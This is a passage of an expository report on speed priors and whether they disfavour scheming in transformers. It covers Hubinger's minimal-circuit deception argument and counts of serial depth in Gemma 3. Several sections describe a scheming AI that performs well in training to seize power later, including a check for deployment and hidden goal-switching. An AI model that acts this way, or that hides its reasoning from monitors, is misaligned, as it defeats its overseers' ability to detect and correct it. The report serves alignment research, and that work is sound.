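# What a speed prior can mean for neural networks that use the same computation on every pass

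## The speed prior, and why a transformer seems to leave it no room

A speed prior weighs hypotheses, or the programs that embody them, at least partly by how long they take to compute, and gives less weight to slower ones. The idea comes from the theory of inductive inference, the mathematical study of how to predict the rest of a sequence from its beginning. Many explanations always fit the same beginning, so a predictor needs a prior, which is a way to weigh them before seeing any data. The best-known prior weighs them by simplicity.

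Around 2022, writers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, began using the term in a second way. Some argue that neural network training has something like a speed prior, or could have one, and that this helps safety because a network that plans or plots has to compute more than one that merely responds. But these networks are mostly transformers, and a standard transformer does nearly the same amount of computation on every run, so it is not obvious what "faster" could mean for one.

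### From the shortest program to the fastest

Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, defines simplicity exactly. It weights each string by the probability that a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) prints it when given coin flips as its program. A particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight and short programs dominate. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that needs a billion years counts as much as one of equal length that needs a second. No algorithm can compute the prior exactly.

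Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, devised a measure that counts both length and time. The Levin complexity of a string, written Kt, is the smallest value of

L + log₂ t

over all programs that print the string, where L is the program's length in bits and t the number of steps it takes. Since time enters through its logarithm, doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. The exchange rate is lenient: a program can run a thousand times longer for the price of ten bits.

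*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) builds a prior on this basis. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) motivates this prior by arguing that if some machine generates what we observe, it presumably has limited resources too. All the strings that no method can compute within time t should therefore together get a weight at most proportional to 1/t. The construction runs every program in phases. In phase i, each program of length L ≤ i bits gets 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps. The phase carries weight 2⁻ⁱ, and within it each program that prints the string contributes 2⁻ᴸ.

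Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that this gives each program a weight of about 2⁻²ᴸ/t. Length counts twice because a longer program runs in a later phase and also gets less weight within that phase. They proposed a simpler variant, 2⁻ᴸ/t, which turns Levin's measure directly into a probability.

Suppose that three programs all print the same string of a few hundred digits:

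| Program | Length L | Steps t | Length only: 2⁻ᴸ | Schmidhuber's prior: 2⁻²ᴸ/t | The 2016 variant: 2⁻ᴸ/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| B | 25 bits | 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ |
| C | 35 bits | 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 2⁻³⁵ | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ |

On length alone, A beats B by 32 to 1. Once time counts, B beats A by 1,024 to 1 on Schmidhuber's prior and by 32,768 to 1 on the variant. The two priors disagree about program C, which is as fast as B but ten bits longer. C beats A by 32 to 1 on the variant but loses to A by 1,024 to 1 on Schmidhuber's prior. So even the original definitions mix speed with brevity, and how much weight each gets can decide which program ranks higher.

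The variant keeps the property that Schmidhuber wanted. Filan and colleagues proved that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t, and that only the fastest programs matter on long sequences. They also proved that a predictor using the variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any deterministic sequence that some program generates in polynomial time. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, though not in polynomial time.

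### Worst-case time and average time

Those priors concern programs that print a single string. A trained network handles many inputs, so "running time" needs a further definition. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, uses "speed prior" for a class of preferences in the 2022 post *Musings on the Speed Prior*. Some combine the length of a program with the number of steps it takes on a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that works one step at a time. Others describe the computation as a circuit, a graph of elementary operations without loops, and measure its size (the number of operations) or its depth (the longest path from input to output).

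A speed prior based on step counts can favour programs with a lower maximum over all inputs (a maximum speed prior) or a lower average over some distribution of inputs (an average speed prior). Suppose there are four equally common inputs, three easy and one hard. A plain program takes 10 steps on each easy input and 100 on the hard one. A second program gives the same answers but takes 60 extra steps on each easy input for computation that its answers don't need. Both programs have a maximum of 100 steps, so a maximum speed prior cannot separate them. Their averages are 32.5 and 77.5 steps, so an average speed prior favours the plain program.

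*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the alignment debate, credits Paul Colognese with the conclusion that the average version may be much more robust against deceptive programs. Under the maximum version, a program that misbehaves only when the task leaves it time to spare receives no extra penalty.

For a network that does the same work on every input, though, the maximum and the average are the same number.

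### What happens in one forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and in a language model it yields one token. The network first turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The layers run one after another, and each has two parts. For each token, attention computes how relevant every earlier token is and adds a mixture of the information those tokens carry, weighted by relevance. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one.

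Nearly all the arithmetic in this process consists of multiplying vectors by tables of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (also called weights). Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the resulting cost per token as roughly

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

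where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, and the width is the length of the residual-stream vector. The second term is the price of comparing tokens with one another in attention.

The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By the paper's counting rule, it has about 1.47 billion parameters and uses about 2.95 billion operations per token. With a context of 1,024 tokens, attention adds about 0.16 billion, or five per cent. Attention's share grows with the length of the text. At 100,000 tokens, the same formula would make attention take five times as many operations as everything else together. The formula has no term for the difficulty of the input, so "What is two plus two?" and an unsolved problem in number theory take the same number of operations if they have the same number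 of tokens.

Recent papers still use this rule. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts two operations per parameter per token, plus the parameter-free part of attention. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the same count per token for a transformer, excluding that part of attention, whether the model is training, reading a prompt or generating text. A mixture-of-experts layer is divided into many subnetworks, and a router activates only a few for each token, so the count there is two operations per active parameter.

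A fixed-compute network performs the same operations on every input of a given length, however difficult the input is. Engineers can build other kinds. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) train a router that lets only some tokens through the full computation at a given layer, whereas ordinary transformers spread their operations uniformly over a text. The total computation is still fixed in advance, and only its distribution over the tokens varies.

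A model can still use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, takes one forward pass per token. The extra tokens can even be meaningless. *Think before you speak* (2023) adds "pause" tokens and calculates how many extra layers would take the same amount of computation. Total running time therefore varies, and a developer who penalises long reasoning penalises running time directly, so the puzzle is only about the single pass.

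### The claim that speed favours heuristics

A speed prior is supposed to disfavour search and scheming. Search generates several candidate actions or answers, evaluates them and selects one. A heuristic maps features of the input directly to an answer, without comparing candidates. In chess, "take back whatever has just taken one of your pieces" is a heuristic, while going through the legal moves and considering how the opponent would reply to each is search.

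In the alignment literature, the distinction goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, whereas humans also run their own goal-directed searches. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its inner workings. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well without optimising for anything, and two networks could give the same answers on every training example even though only one of them searches.

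Search typically has a short description but runs slowly, much like program A in the table. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, another post from 2022, contrasts it with a lookup table of ready-made answers, which takes longer to describe but runs faster. If so, a preference for speed favours stored rules. That preference may hurt performance. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger imagines a program that has to model spheres bouncing in a box. If each sphere meets only its near neighbours during training, the faster program checks only neighbours for collisions, and it fails once the spheres begin to mix.

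Scheming means performing well in training as a means to gain power later for some other goal. The argument that it takes extra time is that a straightforward model only has to work out how to do the task, while a schemer also has to work out, in some form, that doing the task well now serves its real goal. Hubinger describes this as planning at one further remove. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examined the case for expecting schemers at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023), adds that a schemer has to check whether the moment to defect has come. The boldest version of the claim is a conjecture in *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*. It says that, for any set of tasks that do not require deception, the program that reaches a given level of performance with the fewest average steps, fewest maximum steps, smallest circuit size or smallest circuit depth is not deceptive. Part of the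 debate over this conjecture concerns minimal circuits, the smallest ones that do a given job.

Suppose two networks have the architecture of GPT-2, but one searches for its answers while the other applies heuristics. Each needs about 3.1 billion operations per token, so t is the same for both in the formula 2⁻ᴸ/t. The comparison then depends only on description length, as it would under the simplicity prior. A commenter on Hubinger's post made the same objection, that deep networks with the same number of layers all run at about the same speed, unless one means "something weird" by speed.

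Supporters of the argument recognize this difficulty. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* grants that networks in practice run for a fixed number of layers, and it looks for the speed prior in the developers' budgets instead. More computation per answer leaves fewer answers to train on, so developers have reason to keep it low. That incentive is real, but it affects the choice of architecture and the number of passes. Once developers have chosen, for example, 48 layers and one pass, a network that searches uses the same amount of computation as one that relies on heuristics.

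### Four readings of "faster"

For the claim to hold for a single pass, "faster" has to mean something other than taking less time. Research on trained networks repeatedly uses four candidate meanings, often without naming them.

On the depth-used reading, a computation is faster if it reaches its answer in fewer of the available layers. Suppose the residual stream already points strongly to the right token by layer 12 of 48, and the other 36 layers don't change the prediction. The network still runs those layers, but it didn't need them to reach the answer.

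On the capacity reading, a computation is "faster" if it takes up less of the network's limited weights, neurons and layers, which leaves more for other computations. Of the possible readings, this one is closest to circuit size. Hubinger remarks that a preference for small circuits already includes some preference for simplicity, since the number of operations in a circuit is a kind of description length.

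The serial-depth reading counts the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, as circuit depth does. Work done in parallel doesn't lengthen the chain, so scoring eight candidate moves at once takes no longer a chain than scoring one. Working out a reply to a reply to a move does lengthen it, and the number of layers limits how long the chain can be in one pass.

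Finally, the sparsity reading concerns how many of the network's neurons, experts or connections are active on a given token.

These quantities can vary independently. A huge store of memorised answers may need only a couple of dependent steps and a handful of active neurons at a time, yet fill a large part of the weights, so it is fast by serial depth and sparsity but slow by capacity. A two-step computation in layers 40 and 41 has a short chain but settles the answer late. The difference between maximum and average also applies to some of the readings. The number of layers used and the number of active neurons can change from one input to the next, so averaging them makes sense. But the weights that store a mechanism (a part of a trained network that does an identifiable job) are occupied all the time, even if the mechanism does something on only one input in a million.

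### Two ways training could prefer it

A definition of "faster" specifies what a faster network would have less of, but training can favour that network only if something in training depends on that quantity. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training objective. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a property such as speed or simplicity can affect which network training produces.

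In the frame that Carlsmith calls "contributors to reward", training selects only for performance, and speed matters only as far as it helps performance. In this report, "pressure through the loss" means that training disfavours a computation because it worsens performance on the training objective. If plotting takes up layers or neurons that could have improved next-token prediction, the loss is higher than it could be, which creates pressure to remove the plotting.

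The other frame, "extra criteria", allows training to select for things besides performance. When two networks perform equally well, training still tends to produce one rather than the other because of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the parameters' random starting values, or the architecture. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, which means anything other than the data that makes a learning process prefer one solution to another. Carlsmith points out that a strong inductive bias may even lead to a network that fits the training data slightly worse, as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory to one that fits better.

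Hubinger objected, in discussion with Carlsmith, that the two frames are two ways of looking at the same question. On his view, one can hold the biases fixed and ask which network has the best loss, or hold the loss fixed and ask which network the biases favour. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the choice of frame unimportant, and the two frames do lead to different experiments. If the pressure acts through the loss, some computation must lower performance, and one can try to measure by how much. One could detect a bias beyond the loss only by comparing networks that perform equally well.

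Developers can also create a pressure through the loss deliberately, by adding a penalty to the training objective. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests penalizing the size of a growing network, the average number of activations in a forward pass, or an estimate of the network's depth as a circuit. The standard objective for training a language model on text has no such penalty. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, trained their models on cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the network gave to the actual next token.

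## The minimal-circuit argument: a network's running time and an algorithm's running time

The hope that speed rules out scheming developed from a question the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* in 2018, which was whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a hostile optimiser. A Boolean circuit works on ones and zeros using elementary operations called gates, such as AND and OR. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that predicted well in the past, in order to use it on the future. The search may find what Christiano called a "daemon", an agent with its own goals that predicts well because only good predictors survive the search. When circumstances change, the daemon may start giving whatever predictions serve its goals.

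Christiano was fairly sure that Solomonoff's prior has this problem, because it allows unlimited computation. He suspected that a search for pure computational efficiency does not. A daemon has to work out that it should predict well, and a circuit that predicts without this reasoning would be smaller and could never conclude that it should not predict well. He had no proof, and one obstacle he saw was that a circuit's parts can be as scrambled as an encrypted text. In that case, no efficient procedure could find and remove the unnecessary reasoning, even if a smaller circuit exists.

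The intuition also covers only agents that do the job as a means to some other goal. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, gave the example of evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success. Humans could not have worked out a good way to live from that goal alone, so they ended up with direct goals such as eating tasty food and making friends. A minimal circuit for the same job might well contain such goals too, since they save a long chain of reasoning, and it would keep pursuing them in situations where they no longer help. Christiano agreed. A preference for small circuits could therefore remove scheming and still leave a system that pursues the wrong goals.

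### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that a minimal circuit can be deceptive if two premises hold. He calls any policy deceptive if it fails in a malign way on some input, which is broader than what this report means by "scheming". The tasks in his argument are Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

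1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B works by learning. It searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs that policy. Hubinger's example is a set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data".
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Merge all the tasks into one. Each episode of the merged task begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and then a starting state from that task. Actions and rewards stay as they were, and no move leads from one original task into another.
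4. The expected reward on the merged task is then the average of the expected rewards on the original ones. A circuit that earns 8, 9, 10 and 5 on four tasks earns 8 on the merged task.
5. So a circuit reaches B on the merged task exactly when it reaches B on average over the original set. The smallest such circuit is the same in both cases, and it is deceptive on the states that come from the task in step 2.

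There is then a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, contrary to Christiano's conjecture.

The main question is why step 2 might hold when the outer selection is for efficiency. Hubinger answers that the fastest way to search for a policy does not find the fastest policy. Suppose a learner tests candidate programs from the shortest upwards, and two programs solve the task. P is 10 bits long and takes 1,000 steps per run, while Q is 20 bits long and takes 10 steps. There are about 2,000 programs of up to 10 bits and about 2.1 million of up to 20. Even if the learner allows 1,000 steps per test when searching for P and only 10 when searching for Q, finding P takes about 2 million steps and finding Q takes about 21 million. Q's faster runs make up the difference only after some 19,000 runs, so if the learner needs the policy just once, the fastest procedure overall stops at P.

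The inner search thus favours short programs, even though the outer search favoured fast ones. Short programs worried Christiano because a powerful optimiser with a very simple goal may have a short description, and most simple goals differ from the developer's. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", because a circuit selected for being small will not necessarily select for small circuits itself.

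### How much the proof establishes

One commenter noticed that the proof makes no use of what "deceptive" means. Every step still holds if the word is replaced with any other property, such as "outputs a prime number on some input". The proof doesn't need the circuit to perform a search either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks has a property on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. The converse is trivial because a set can have one member. Hubinger accepted this, and replied that the details about search are there to make the premises plausible. That seems right, but then merging the tasks contributes very little to the argument, which is as strong as the claims that a minimal circuit would learn and that what it learned would be deceptive.

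Another commenter doubted the first of these claims. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognises images, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best of all possible circuits, whether or not anyone could find it. The commenter therefore saw no reason why it wouldn't contain the finished policy. If the smallest circuit leaves out plotting because it is superfluous, it should also leave out the search and keep only the result. For several tasks, nested "if" conditions could identify the task and run the ready-made policy for it.

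Hubinger replied that a circuit grows with each ready-made answer it stores. If a finished policy takes 1,000 gates per task and a general learner takes a million, the learner is smaller once there are more than a thousand tasks. As an example of a large family of tasks, he gave finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he thought it would be hard to beat gradient descent, the method of repeatedly stepping downhill. The commenter granted that a plain lookup table would lose if the inputs were unlimited, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to win. Neither could settle this, since nobody can compute the smallest circuit for an interesting task. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses compute and memory inefficiently, which supports the commenter's view for programs with a fixed compute budget.

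Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, though he did not think it should scare researchers away from speed priors. He suggested that if penalising computation made an outer search safe without hurting performance, evaluators who understood why could also reward a model for searching that way internally. He was unsure whether this would work.

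During the exchange about ready-made policies, the commenter also argued that a minimal circuit and a fastest program are nearly equivalent, because a machine can simulate a circuit one gate at a time, in time proportional to the number of gates. That is true, but a circuit whose gates all operate as soon as their inputs arrive takes time proportional to its depth. Hubinger had said that a minimal circuit differs from a fastest program because it must be small in width as well as depth, and the commenter eventually withdrew the point.

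### Does a larger network run more slowly?

The same confusion returned in 2022, this time about neural networks, when Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* offered double descent as evidence that speed priors hurt performance. Test error, the error on examples a model did not see in training, classically follows a U-shaped curve as models grow: it falls, then rises as they begin to fit noise. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) describes the newer finding that test error can fall again once a model has more parameters than training examples. Test error peaks near the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. Hubinger used model size as a proxy for speed, since a larger model needs more computation to run. Under that assumption, the fastest model that fits the data is the smallest one that does, and its size is near the peak in test error.

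The commenter who objected to this argument noted that double-descent experiments vary a network's width, not its depth, and held that networks with equally many layers run at about the same speed. A simple network of 10 layers, each with 100 neurons that receive input from all 100 neurons of the layer before, has 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 weights. With 200 neurons per layer, it has 400,000 weights and needs four times as many multiplications. On parallel hardware, however, running time depends on the longest chain of operations that have to wait for one another. All the multiplications within a layer can happen at once, while adding up 100 products in pairs takes 7 rounds and adding up 200 takes 8. With one round for the multiplications and one for the neuron's response, the chain grows from 9 to 10 operations per layer, or from 90 to 100 for the whole network. The wider network therefore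 takes four times as long on a machine that does one operation at a time, but only about a tenth longer on one with unlimited parallel hardware.

So Hubinger and the commenter were both right, about different quantities. Hubinger's post already contained a similar reply to his own argument, in the part written from the viewpoint of a defender of speed priors. He wrote there that double descent may be evidence against favouring small size, but that the same does not seem to hold for depth. Research on scaling had found that models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth looks compatible with good performance. He noted that this defence keeps only half of the possible speed priors, those based on circuit depth and maximum Turing-machine steps, and gives up those based on circuit size and average steps. However, circuit depth and maximum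 Turing-machine steps correspond only loosely, since parallel work adds to a Turing machine's maximum number of steps but not to a circuit's depth.

The commenter also complained that intuitions about programs are a poor guide to large networks. They thought the most important prior is how likely a mechanism is under the random starting values of the weights. That would be a bias beyond the loss, and it need not be related to speed.

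A more basic limitation of the double descent experiments is that they compare trained networks of different sizes. A developer can use the results to choose a size, but they cannot show which of two computations training favours within a network of one size. The results also don't refute a prior that favours simpler models. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) gives a Bayesian interpretation of the phenomenon, which it describes as compatible with the tendency of Bayesian models to favour simpler explanations.

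### A branch that saves time only in a program

Consider the instruction "if the input is easy, do A, otherwise do B". Let A be a heuristic that takes 100 operations and B a search that takes 10,000, and let the test for easiness take 10. Suppose 99 inputs in 100 are easy. A program runs the test and then only the branch it needs, which comes to

10 + 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 209

operations on average. A program that always searches takes 10,000, so adding the heuristic makes it nearly 50 times faster.

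A dense network uses every weight on every pass, so it cannot skip B. It computes the test, A and B in parallel and then combines the results. If g is 1 for an easy input and 0 for a hard one, the output is g × A + (1 − g) × B, which takes four more operations. Suppose the longest chain of dependent operations is 3 for the test, 5 for A and 50 for B. The final multiplication and addition then bring the network's longest chain to 52.

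| Algorithm | Average program time | Maximum program time | Circuit size | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (wrong on hard inputs) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Always B | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Test, then A or B | 209 | 10,010 | 10,114 | 52 |

Only average program time improves when a system that searches adds a heuristic for easy cases. The other three measures get slightly worse, and to improve them the system has to drop the search altogether, which makes it fail on one input in a hundred. The analogy with a busy person who answers most questions by habit and thinks only about the hard ones therefore gives no reason to expect the same division of labour inside a fixed-compute network. Training may still produce this division, but it would need some other advantage, such as greater accuracy on the easy inputs.

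The branch also matters for scheming. Let A now stand for doing the task as intended and B for planning to seize power, and let the test check whether the system has left training. During training the answer is always no, so a program takes 110 operations instead of 100, and the dormant plan adds only the check to its running time. The circuit, however, has 10,114 gates instead of 100. Hubinger also mentions that Turing-machine time alone can't define a probability distribution and needs something like simplicity added to it. Infinitely many programs finish within ten steps, because a program can contain any amount of code that never runs, whereas only finitely many circuits have ten gates.

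The hundredfold penalty assumes that B needs its own machinery. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* describes a schemer that doesn't. It checks whether it is out of training, for example by looking for the factors of a number too large for its developers to have factored, then loads either the intended goal or its own and passes it to a single planner. An honest version would need all of this except the check and the second goal. The schemer is therefore slightly slower and more complex than the honest version, and it also uses slightly more gates.

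Choosing the smallest circuit can even favour extra computation. One reader answered Christiano's question with a circuit that has to predict what a person would say after thinking for n steps, where n is at most, say, 100. If simulating one step takes 1,000 gates, the circuit needs 100,000 gates for the simulation, plus some for a selector that picks out the answer after step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always reports the answer after step 100. It predicts correctly on the training inputs as long as the simulated person settles on an answer by step n and doesn't change it afterwards, and it gives that person up to 99 extra steps to think about other things. A program penalised for running time would stop at step n.

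### A lookup that takes one layer

Now suppose the task is to find one item among n, such as the earlier mention of a name in a text of 1,024 tokens. A simple program compares the name with one token after another and stops when it finds a match. This takes 1,024 comparisons at worst and about 512 on average if the item is equally likely to be anywhere. Attention compares the current token with all 1,024 in one layer, even if the item comes first and the program would need only one comparison.

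Attention's chain of dependent operations is short. If the comparison uses vectors of 64 numbers, multiplying them takes one round and adding up the products takes six. Turning the 1,024 scores into weights that sum to one takes an exponential, ten rounds of addition and a division. Mixing the tokens' information by those weights takes one round of multiplication and ten of addition, for a total of 30 operations in sequence. Doubling the length of the text doubles both the program's worst case and attention's total work, but the chain grows only from 30 operations to 32, still within one layer.

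The same goes for what a network has memorised. Each neuron in a feed-forward block can compare the incoming vector with one stored pattern, so 1,024 patterns take 1,024 neurons and no extra layers. Hubinger had warned that a strong enough speed bias, whether on circuit depth or Turing-machine time, produces a lookup table. A commenter on his post pointed out that this is not quite true for circuit depth. A circuit can find an entry in a table by repeatedly halving the candidates, so a table of a million entries needs about 20 selections in a row. If the right answer is the last binary digit of the input, a circuit can read it in a single step, so the rule needs a shallower and smaller circuit than the table. Hubinger answered that he had assumed the function to be deeper than a table, which he thought a mild assumption for any realistic task. Under that assumption, a bias towards shallow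 circuits would favour memorising, although a bias towards small ones would strongly discourage it.

The commenter preferred to measure speed by what a physical machine could achieve, with wires that take up space and signals that take time to travel. Giant tables are slow by that measure because signals must travel a long way to reach their far ends. Hubinger thought this was basically a preference for small circuits. The commenter disagreed because minimizing circuit size means choosing a circuit ten times as deep if it saves one gate, which a physical measure typically wouldn't favor.

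Lookup also weakens the argument that a schemer must spend time working out what its developers want. Hubinger observes that a model with memory could store the conclusion and look it up. The speed penalty on this step would then cover only the time the lookup takes. A program might have to scan many records to find the conclusion, while a transformer could retrieve it as part of a layer that runs anyway.

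### Which claims about time carry over

Claims about how many sequential steps an algorithm needs also apply to the network. If each of an algorithm's 200 steps depends on the one before, and the network can do only 100 such steps per pass, it cannot run that algorithm in a single pass. It might still give the same answers by a shallower method, such as a lookup table, so the limit rules out the algorithm but not necessarily the behaviour.

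Claims about an algorithm's total work carry over to networks as claims about size. Suppose a program evaluates eight chess moves by running the same 5,000-parameter routine eight times. The program stores the routine once. A network that does all this for a single token in a single pass needs eight copies, or 40,000 weights, because a token's vector passes through each layer's weights only once. If each evaluation depends on the last, the copies also have to be in successive layers. Search looked attractive under a simplicity prior because a short loop can do a lot of work, but a network that has to copy the routine loses much of that brevity. Transformers recover some of it by applying the same weights to every token, so the eight moves could share one copy if each had its own token position.

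The time an algorithm saves by stopping early or skipping a branch does not carry over to a network that uses the same computation on every pass, so claims that the algorithm is usually quick do not carry over either.

To apply to a single forward pass, the claim that a schemer needs extra time therefore has to become a claim about depth or size, and one can increase without much change in the other. Suppose that doing the task takes 40 dependent operations and deducing that good performance serves a hidden goal takes 5. The chain is 45 operations long if the deduction has to come first, but still about 40 if the network makes the deduction alongside the task and needs the result only at the end. In the second case, scheming uses some extra weights but adds almost no depth.

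## Gemma 3: counting the serial steps in one forward pass

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind counted the longest chain of dependent operations in a forward pass of Gemma 3, a family of language models whose weights Google publishes. A model's opaque serial depth is their term for how much sequential computation it can do between one readable result and the next. An ordinary transformer produces a readable token at the end of every pass, so its opaque serial depth is the longest chain within a single pass, measured on the longest text the model accepts.

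### A definition that doesn't depend on layers

The obvious measure would be the number of layers, but people disagree about what a layer is. Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, might count as a layer of its own or as part of another one, and attention involves more steps in a row than a single multiplication by a table of weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead. Let f be the function that a network with S parameters computes. Its depth is

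Depth(f) = min over circuits C of the longest path in C,

where C can be any circuit that computes f and whose size is at most polynomial in S. The definition refers to the function and not to the code, so two programs that implement the same network in different ways get the same depth.

Without the limit on size, the measure could undercount serial steps. A lookup table with an entry for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs can compute any function of n bits at a depth of about n, so a calculation on 30 bits that takes a million steps in a row would have a depth of only about 30. "Polynomial in S" allows a circuit of S² or S³ gates, for example, but not 2ˢ. The limit hardly matters for current transformers because their input is so large. The smallest Gemma 3 model accepts 32,768 tokens and turns each into 1,152 numbers, so a table over all 38 million numbers would be far deeper than the network.

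The circuits work on whole numbers and fractions of a fixed precision, not on single bits. A gate can combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum. It can also apply a piecewise smooth function, such as the exponential or the square root, to one number. Each gate counts as one step, so adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n serial steps, rounded up.

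Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper limit on the minimum depth, and the network's own operations form such a circuit. The counting algorithm works backwards from each readable output and stops when it reaches a readable input. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among the operations that feed into it.

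### From nine steps to 11,662

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input number, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output number. Each hidden neuron's last step is to replace negative values with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4.
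- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds (2 steps), which takes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 24 multiplications, but no path passes through more than three.

The count for Gemma 3 works the same way but includes more kinds of operation. The smallest model has 26 layers. Attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens in 22 of them and the whole text in the other four. A layer with the 512-token window has a chain of 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward block, 2 for adding their results to the residual stream, and 68 for four normalisations, which rescale vectors and make up two fifths of the chain. A layer whose attention covers the full 32,768 tokens takes 181 steps. Together the layers take 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442 steps, and converting tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to predictions at the end takes another 48.

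| Model | Layers | Depth for a text of T tokens | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 serial steps to the largest model's chain of more than 11,000.

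The researchers also wrote a program that does the count within seconds. Its counts are about 28 per cent higher than those done by hand because it misses some shortcuts, such as folding the addition of a constant into a sum that the network computes anyway. The program gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active on each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower than dense ones.

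But the mixture-of-experts model also has fewer layers than Gemma (28 against 48), and the researchers counted its depth for a shorter text (512 tokens against 128,000). The difference in text length accounts for about 130 steps by the formula in the table. The number of layers matters much more, since 28 layers of Gemma's kind would take only about 6,600 steps. The comparison supports the claim that experts, which sit side by side, let a developer add parameters without adding layers.

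### Architectures with longer chains

For a transformer with L layers, width D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D).

Other designs let the chain grow much faster. In a recurrent network, each token's computation passes a running state to the next token's, so a path can go up through the layers at most L times and along the text at most T times, which gives (L + T) × log D. With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. If nobody can read those vectors, all the passes form one chain, and the depth for K passes is K × L × (log T + log D). A thousand such passes would raise the limit for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. If a model can also store unreadable vectors in a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, L, T and D no longer limit the depth.

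These formulas describe how the operations are normally arranged, but depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, which can be much shallower. For example, developers usually run the Mamba architecture recurrently, one token after another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that proposed its own version of the measure in 2026, points out that an equivalent computation handles the tokens in parallel. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately greater than a transformer's, even when the software processes the tokens one at a time.

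### Redwood's count of the same model

Redwood keeps the idea of the longest unreadable path but changes the rules for circuits. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have at most a fixed 10²⁶ gates. This limit replaces "polynomial in S", which has a definite meaning only for a family of ever larger networks. The circuit must compute the same function as the model, though it may round numbers differently or add them in another order. A shallower model that only scores as well on benchmarks doesn't qualify.

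For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

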